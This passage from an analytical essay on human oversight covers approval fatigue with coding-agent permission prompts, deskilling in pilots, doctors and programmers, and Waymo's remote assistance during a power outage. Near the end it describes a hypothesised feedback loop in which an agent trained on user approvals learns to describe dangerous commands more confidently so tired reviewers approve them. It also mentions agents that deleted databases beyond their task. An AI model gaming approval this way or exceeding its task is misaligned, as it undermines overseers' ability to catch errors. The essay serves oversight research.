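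| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | Habituation | Tiredness, growing trust, or faster clickers in this group |
| Yu and colleagues' reviewers | Habituation over months | Better code from the agents |
| Anthropic's analysts | Influence of the agent's advice | Persuasive arguments for reasonable options |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | People did not know which evidence they needed | Too much trust in the tests they ran |

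If reviewers are bored, a company can shorten their shifts. If they have become habituated to prompts, they need fewer of them, or prompts that look different when the stakes are high. Excessive trust is harder to correct because the agent is right most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. This would measure all three problems together, and it might also remind people that the agent can be wrong. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

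### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic calls the problem with permission prompts "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, also calls it a serious weakness. Their evidence often starts with the approval rate. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March post and 97% according to the August one.

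A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users approve all the harmless ones, a perfect reviewer of 100,000 prompts refuses 100 and approves 99.90%. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous prompts refuses about 14 and approves the other 86, but their approval rate is 99.99%, less than 0.1 percentage points higher.

Approving prompts without reading them may be reasonable. If a developer's time costs her company $80 an hour, spending thirty seconds reading a prompt costs it 67 cents. If a dangerous command would do $10,000 of damage and she would always catch it by reading, then reading is worth the cost when more than one prompt in 15,000 is dangerous. But Anthropic puts the number of decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, and reading 200 prompts carefully would take her 100 minutes. Nobody seems to have published how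 often prompts are dangerous in ordinary work, so we can't tell whether most users read too little.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off altogether. These settings reduce the number of people who see a prompt and could catch a dangerous command by reading it carefully.

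In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without reading closely. Even among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, compared with 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more prompts. The developers reported their own behaviour, and the sample was not representative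 of developers in general.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having an AI model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

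This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People may have kept manual approval on for risky work, as Anthropic advises. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary sessions.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The same people are apparently more willing to say no to a whole plan than to a single action.

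One reason may be that a plan is about what the user wants. The developer knows better than anyone whether she wants the old accounts to keep working. A single command is harder to judge if she has not followed the agent's work. She also sees only one plan, at the start of a task, when she is still thinking about it. Dozens of prompts then arrive after she has moved on to her email.

Wu and colleagues' respondents seem to pay most attention to the same kind of question. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, but misunderstandings may just be more common than dangerous commands.

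The 39% is not a detection rate either, because nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans to see who would notice them. Plans may be wrong more often than individual commands, and many rejections probably mean "change this part". People also lose little by rejecting a plan before any work exists, and those who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with.

Individual prompts can work when they are few and concern something the user cares about. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, watched people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes. When the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always checked what it was about to do. They avoided more of the manipulation than people who used the websites without an agent on ten of the sixteen tasks, and less on two.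 But they tended to look only at what the agent had selected, not at the other products on the page.

How much a question covers also affects what an answer means. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the developer refuses a command that deletes the old accounts, the agent may look for another way to delete them. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired.

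People and automated checks may be good at different parts of the job. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its March post, auto mode correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant by "clean up", even if she would not have noticed the command. It would be sensible for people to approve the goal and the approach, and for software to check each command against them.

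This works only for steps the agent can plan in advance. The agent that deleted Crane's database would not have listed the deletion in a plan, because it chose that step only after hitting a login problem. Likewise, the developer's agent decided in its third minute to drop the old accounts. It would have to send her a revised plan, and if it did that for every small change, she would soon be approving plans without reading them too.

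## Skill decay in airline pilots, doctors and programmers

The developer can judge a plan or command only if she still knows how to do the work herself, but she practises less as the agent does more. Airline pilots have had this problem for decades because they leave most of each flight to automation but must be able to fly without it.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Airline pilots keep flying, but they spend hours watching computers do the thinking tasks, and it was unclear whether watching would preserve those skills.

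### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings in a NASA simulator, at an airport most of them had never used.

The researchers switched off the autopilot, and then also the flight director with its steering bars. In another part of the test, pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts instead of the computer that normally follows the route. The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts for three instrument faults, then created those faults.

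| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Following a course by hand during arrival | 1 of 48 courses missed |
| Holding a speed by hand during arrival | 7 of 48 speeds missed, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots were at least two nautical miles out |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots did not |
| Noticing and handling a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
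| Handling false speed readings | 15 of 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

The first two rows are for flying with the autopilot and flight director both off. Pilots' hand-flying skills had declined a little but were mostly intact. Speed control was worst with the autopilot off and the flight director on. During abandoned landings, pilots missed 12 of 32 speeds in this condition and only 2 of 32 with both systems off, so taking over part of a job may sometimes be harder than taking over all of it.

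The pilots did much worse at navigation, and only one completed it without an error. Almost all of them could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. Their errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this is "flat-out intellectual work".

The pilots were good at noticing faults but less good at investigating them. All 16 said something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not look at the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. The pilots also faced false speed readings from a blocked sensor system, much as on Air France 447. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning. Eight had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the others had between four and thirteen.

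Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the evidence of decay depends on their own reports of thorough early training. Three of the 16 did not report much early training in diagnosing puzzling instrument readings, and may never have been good at it. The pilots had also practised some tasks more recently than others. Eleven sometimes flew without the autopilot, but none practised navigating by beacons. The group did well with both the autopilot and the flight director off, even though only two pilots sometimes flew that way, so recent practice can't explain the whole difference in performance between tasks.

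Writers on pilot training still rely heavily on this study and on the research from the 1970s. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result for hand-flying might not hold if airlines trained new pilots less thoroughly in that skill. They also did not test hand-flying at cruising altitude, where the BEA thought lack of practice had contributed to the Air France accident.

### Why the difference matters for agent users

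When the developer takes over from an AI agent, she has to work out what state the nineteen changed files have left the program in and what should happen next. If a number looks wrong, she has to find another source to check it against. These tasks resemble the ones the pilots did badly, and almost none of the work resembles hand-flying. She may also overestimate how well she has kept her skills if she can still write a few lines of code as fluently as ever.

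But the developer gets some practice, since reviewing an agent's work involves reading code and looking for mistakes. How much this helps probably depends on how closely she reads.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, and they found some evidence for this. About every two minutes, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew with both systems off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but with only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. Some people may also concentrate less well in general, which would affect both their monitoring and their navigation.

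### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling from AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The clinics used it on some days but not others.

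The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

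The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work may explain the fall. The patients may also have differed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

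Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days when the AI was on. This was also below the earlier rate, though the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would lower the rates both with and without the AI. Deskilling could too, if the AI only partly made up for the lost skill.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still performed 648 examinations without AI, only about a fifth fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they were using their skill less carefully but may not have lost it.

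A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but some of them did few examinations in that phase, and once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the rate was about the same as at the start.

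Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. He and his Norwegian colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, the two studies give weak evidence that doctors who regularly use AI do worse when they work without it, and no good evidence that the effect lasts.

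### Programmers who never learned the library

Someone who never learned a skill may be as unable to take over as someone who has lost it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked.

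Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group scored 67%. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the largest gap was in questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill the developer most needs when she takes over. People with the assistant finished the task about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

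Over half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience. The result therefore applies to experienced people learning something new, such as the developer with her new login library. She might approve all nineteen files and still be unable to find a fault in any of them.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their scores. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six groups by pattern of use. In three groups, people asked for explanations or otherwise tried to understand the code, and these groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The other three averaged between 24% and 39%. The groups were very small, and the people who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

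The quiz came straight after a single session, so it is unclear whether the gap would have lasted. The researchers also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged people to let the assistant write the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code.

Studies over longer periods are less conclusive. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except among those linked to teams for elite contests. Such contests may select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The study inferred AI use from practice records, and slow learners may turn to AI more often.

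*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users through three waves of data collection, during which the share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. The study describes an erosion of skills, but it relies on self-reported confidence, which can fall because people have become more realistic or stay high while their skill declines.

No study seems to have followed users of AI agents for months and repeatedly tested them without the agent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Companies have usage records for huge numbers of people, but these don't show what anyone has learned. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups.

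### People who can do the work but stop trying

People may also do worse without AI because they make less effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems and let them skip any. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to solve three more.

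In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI helped weaker participants solve enough to stay in. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a test given before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be chance.

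Skipping explains about two of the six percentage points in the second gap, and probably less. The AI group solved 0.71/0.90 = 79% of the problems they attempted. If they had skipped only 7% of problems and solved the extra ones at the same rate, they would have solved 0.93 × 0.79 = 73% overall, up from 71%. They would probably have solved fewer than that, because people are likely to skip problems they find hard.

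Adults don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, but the control group had just practised by solving the earlier problems themselves. In the AI group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people who had requested AI help did worse once it was gone. In both studies, people chose how to use the AI, so those who relied on it most may have differed in other ways.

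Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments had no reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on their answers. A developer has a much stronger reason when her customers can't log in, but she may put in just as little effort when approving a routine change late on a Friday.

| Why someone does badly after taking over | Evidence | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| They have lost a skill they once had | Casner and colleagues' navigation tests | Regular practice |
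| They never learned it | Shen and Tamkin's quiz | Teaching, and doing some of the work by hand |
| They can do it but don't make the effort | Liu and colleagues' skipped problems | More time, and a reason to care about the result |

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi take the argument further than any of these experiments, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build up knowledge, and that they need this practice to judge the agent's work. People who learn a new task with an agent may never develop that judgement.

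They also describe how this could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired or unskilled users approve bad work, so the model learns to produce whatever gets approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make it even harder for users to notice problems.

Suppose training gives an agent one point for every command the user approves and none for a refusal, and an attentive user approves 99% of harmless commands and 10% of dangerous ones. On average, a harmless command then earns 0.89 points more than a dangerous one. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. If they also approved 99% of harmless ones, the difference would be 0.13 points. An agent that could raise approval of dangerous commands from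 86% to 99% by describing them more confidently would gain as much as it would by choosing harmless commands instead.

This could happen only if developers trained on approvals without checking them against something else, such as tests or the judgement of fresh reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop and do not show that it has occurred. There is more evidence that people lose the ability to oversee agents, but most of it comes from experiments lasting less than an hour and from work that did not involve agents.

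The pilots who kept their minds on the flight navigated better, so "oversight degrades the overseer" is also too broad a description of what happened to the pilots. This suggests that attentive oversight might preserve skill, but people find it very hard to stay attentive to a system that rarely fails, and Casner and colleagues doubted whether training could change that.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to follow and authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They also cite users' accounts of their own decline and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but neither measures how well anyone oversees an agent. The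 Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since the doctors did about as well after using AI as before. Longer studies are needed to settle the dispute.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help with this problem, but point out that people need skill and attention to use them. This is convincing, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved display did not help people catch more wrong answers, and it seemed to make them more confident when they missed one. But some tools don't depend on the user's judgement. A 48-hour delay before a deletion protects beginners and experts equally, provided that someone notices the loss in time.

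Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated AI that well aligned and that regulations require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce it, since people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers. These arguments work against the claim that people are already dispensable, but they are weaker against the more limited claim that software should take over some of the checking. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands far more often than Anthropic's testers did, so skill at reading individual commands may be less worth preserving than skill at judging whether the whole task is on track.

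### Practising without the agent

Aviation rules already treat thinking skills as if they fade faster than manual ones. Casner and colleagues explain that American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments. They recommend that airline pilots practise navigation and fault diagnosis more often, during flights, in regular simulator training or on ordinary computers.

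The kind of practice matters too. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. The comparison is small, but its result is consistent with Casner's earlier finding that pilots respond less well when a familiar emergency takes an unfamiliar form.

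For office workers, Mitchell and colleagues recommend working regularly without AI, or rotating between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, likewise argues that the remedy for a lost skill is simple in principle, because people can return to the practice that AI displaced. The developer might spend two hours every fortnight finding and fixing a fault without her agent. Writing new code from memory would be less useful because it is closer to hand-flying.

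If the agent could have helped her fix the fault in one hour, the practice takes an extra hour of her time, which costs the company $80 a fortnight, or $2,080 a year. Suppose the practice raises the share of errors she catches in reviews from 25% to 35%. If 5% of the agent's actions are wrong and each error costs $1,000, it prevents an extra 0.05 × 0.10 × $1,000 = $5 of expected loss per review. She would need to do 416 reviews a year, or eight a week, to cover the $2,080. If each error cost $10,000, 42 reviews a year would be enough. The ten-point improvement is invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether unaided practice makes people better at reviewing an agent's work.

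A new colleague who has always worked with agents has no old skill to refresh. He would need to learn the basics first, perhaps by doing his first few tasks in each part of the program himself and using AI only for explanations. Until then, he could easily look competent because his finished work would be as good as the agent's. A company would have to test him without the agent to find out whether he had learned the basics, as programming contests do when they ban AI.

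Practice and teaching won't help much if people have the skill but don't use it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing targets that reward volume of output, and having users write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The second takes only a minute or so, but they warn that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

Airlines can rehearse a rare fault in a simulator as often as they like. A software company has no standard simulator, but it can save its own past mistakes as exercises. It could give another developer the nineteen files, the agent's report and the question of whether to archive or delete the old accounts, without mentioning that the count of zero came from the test database. A developer who answers without checking the count's source needs practice in tracing evidence, even if his own code is excellent.

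## Waymo's remote assistants: answering questions for many cars

A driverless taxi has no driver to take back control. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs thousands of these taxis in American cities. When one of its cars encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who may be on another continent. The person supplies only information, and the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. This is much more like an AI agent asking a human a question than like a Level 3 car, which gives its driver seconds to take the wheel.

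### What the assistant sees and may answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car sends a remote assistant a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recording to see what happened just before. The assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path around an obstacle. Other questions are simpler, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

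Waymo's remote assistants do not watch the cars between requests. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explains that its software sends each request to an available assistant with the right certification. The car keeps trying to resolve the situation itself while it waits, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it succeeds before the assistant replies. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from another car.

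Transmission delay is one reason to leave the driving to the car. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. If someone abroad were steering, the video would take a quarter of a second to reach them and their command another quarter to return. At 50 km/h the car would travel about seven metres in that time, before counting the person's reaction time. The delay matters less for a question about cones, because the answer usually stays true for much longer than half a second. The car can also pull over by itself if it loses the connection.

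Some companies allow more direct control. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

Critics think Waymo understates its assistants' role. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though they do not fully operate the cars. Waymo replies that its cars can reject any suggestion. In one of its examples, a car waited to take a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

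A Waymo car can reject an assistant's bad advice only if it can detect the error. If the assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car's sensors can pick up the cyclist. But when the car asks how to interpret a scene, it may have no other way to check the answer. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

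### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* later put the fleet at over 3,800 cars, but Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of assistants.

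Jalopnik also describes the 70 as Waymo's total number of assistants, but the company must employ far more. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each.

The ratio is weak evidence of how much help the cars need, because it doesn't measure how many cars are on the road at once or how often they request help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants step in. Waymo told him requests per mile had fallen over time, but called the figures a trade secret. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

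### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark lights as one where every driver must stop and take turns. They could do this without help, but sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

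Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and replies slowed. Cars that had requested confirmation waited for the reply, so some stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo had been returning some cars to its depots since about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm, it suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

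Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the same car could stop several times. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The 96% would include a car that drove on only after half an hour, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. Even if each stop had lasted just two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours.

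SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records some of the consequences. Driverless cars were involved in 42 reported incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and spent most of the call time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. People trying to report a blocked road therefore had to queue as well.

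Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The cars were still on the streets because they had to park or return to a depot.

The surge in questions may not be the whole explanation. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggested that some cars might have been unable to reach an assistant or have rejected everything the assistants proposed. Waymo's filing mentions only the number of requests. If the networks did fail, the power cut both increased the number of questions and made them harder to answer, much as the ice on Air France 447 both disabled the autopilot and misled the pilots.

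### How a surge becomes a queue

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. The average number of people a fleet keeps busy is

people busy = machines × questions per machine per hour × hours per answer

Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering the resulting 500 questions an hour takes 250 minutes of work, enough to keep about four people busy.

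| Machines | Each asks once every | Time per answer | People busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars | 2 hours | 30 seconds | 4.2 |
| 1,000 cars | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 100 |
| 50 AI agents | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 4.2 |

Four people would slowly fall behind, because the average workload is slightly more than they can handle. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 22 seconds per car with five people on duty and about five seconds with six. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random times, independently of each other. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need help with the same thing at once.

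Suppose six people are on duty when the lights fail. Each car now asks a question after every five minutes of driving, on average, and stops until someone answers. The 1,000 cars initially ask 200 questions a minute, but six people can answer only 12. After 15 minutes, about 890 cars would be stopped. If the power stayed off, the wait for an answer would eventually approach 80 minutes.

San Francisco's evening was much milder than this example, probably because the cars crossed most dark junctions without waiting for an assistant. But hiring enough people to handle a surge like the one in the example would be expensive. A company would need 100 on duty, and on an ordinary day 96 of them would have nothing to do.

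### Asking fewer questions

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote assistants. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which tells the cars there why the traffic lights are dark. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and SFCTA reports that it created a system for prioritizing operational problems.

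This solution removes a human check. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they may have become unnecessary. Outsiders can't judge this, because the company has not published how often an assistant prevented a dangerous crossing by telling a car to wait.

Under the earlier rule, whether an agent should ask depends on the errors a review would prevent and the reviewer time it would take. During a surge, questions queue, and each one also delays all those behind it, including some that may be more urgent. A car or agent that always asks at the same level of uncertainty will therefore ask too much when reviewers are busy, unless it has a safe way to wait.

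Other companies limit their assistants' workload in different ways. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that if nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. That keeps the lorry safe but doesn't get its freight delivered, and pulling over is harder in a city street full of stationary cars.

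### Fifty agents can need as many people as a thousand cars

In the table above, 50 agents keep as many people busy as 1,000 cars, because each agent's question takes ten minutes of reading and each car's takes 30 seconds. If the developer had twelve such agents, answering their questions would take her whole working day. With four people on duty and eight questions already waiting, a car would wait about a minute for someone to start on its question, and an agent would wait more than twenty minutes. The agent's wait usually does less harm, because a waiting car can block an ambulance.

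Questions from agents can surge too. If the company changes the password to its test database, all fifty agents may stop within minutes to ask for the new one. Software could detect that the questions are the same, show the developer one of them and send her answer to every agent, much as Waymo now marks a blackout for the whole fleet. This would save a lot of time, but one wrong answer would affect fifty tasks.

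Like the developer, Waymo's assistants are out of the loop. They know nothing about what happened before the question arrived, and they may never have seen the street. Yet Waymo runs a large taxi service with their help, which suggests that a person can give useful answers without having followed the work, provided that the question is narrow and the screen shows what they need to answer it. The evidence is limited because no company has published how often its assistants are wrong.

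### What agent software could copy

An agent could send evidence with its question, as a car does. The developer's agent asked whether to archive or delete the old accounts because it assumed nobody used them. If it had included the query behind the count of zero and the name of the database, the developer might have noticed the word "test". A counterpart to the rewind button would take her to the point in the log where the agent first made that assumption, so she could read two or three relevant steps instead of forty minutes of work.

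An agent could also keep working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. This would shorten the queue but relies on the agent's judgement. The developer's agent thought it had settled the matter of the old accounts in its third minute, so it never asked whether anyone used them.

Waymo's training might also be worth copying. Assistants practise on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request before they answer live ones. Waymo measures how often they are correct and how long they take, and immediately withdraws an assistant's certification if they make a mistake. A company could test its reviewers the same way on routine questions, such as whether an agent may install a certain package. It would have to measure accuracy as carefully as speed, or reviewers could improve their scores by reading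 less.

### Where open-ended tasks get in the way

A shared pool works only if the people in it can replace each other. Any trained assistant can judge which lane the cones close, because the answer is in the picture. But whether customers with old accounts should still be able to log in depends on what the company wants and has promised them, which a stranger might not learn even from reading all nineteen files. That question has to wait for the developer or a colleague who knows the answer, even if other people are free.

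A developer's answer to an agent also has longer effects than a remote assistant's answer to a car. The advice about the cones hardly matters once the car has passed the roadworks, but the developer's answer becomes part of the program, and the agent may build on it for the rest of the task. To answer well, she has to consider work that doesn't exist yet and so can't be shown on a screen.

Waymo's cars also request help with the same few types of situation thousands of times, so Waymo can design a display and a set of possible answers for each. An agent's questions might vary more, from passwords to refund policy. An agent may also fail to recognise that it should ask, as many agents did on HiL-Bench, and having enough people available to answer doesn't help in that case.

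A company could send requests for access or for approval of routine commands to a pool of trained reviewers, and send questions about what the user wants to whoever assigned the task. If Claude Code's questions are typical, the pool could handle at most about a quarter of all questions for the developer, and those would probably be the quicker ones to answer.

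## Do laboratory findings about automation hold in complex work?

Waymo's remote assistants are trained for the questions they answer, but most experiments on how people cope when automation fails have used students who learned an artificial task for the study. Human factors researchers disagree about whether those results hold for trained people in complex workplaces. Office work with AI agents is even further removed from the experiments, so the dispute is a useful test of how well such findings transfer.

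The disputed finding is the lumberjack effect, named after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls." It predicts that more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended it in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

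### What counts as more automation

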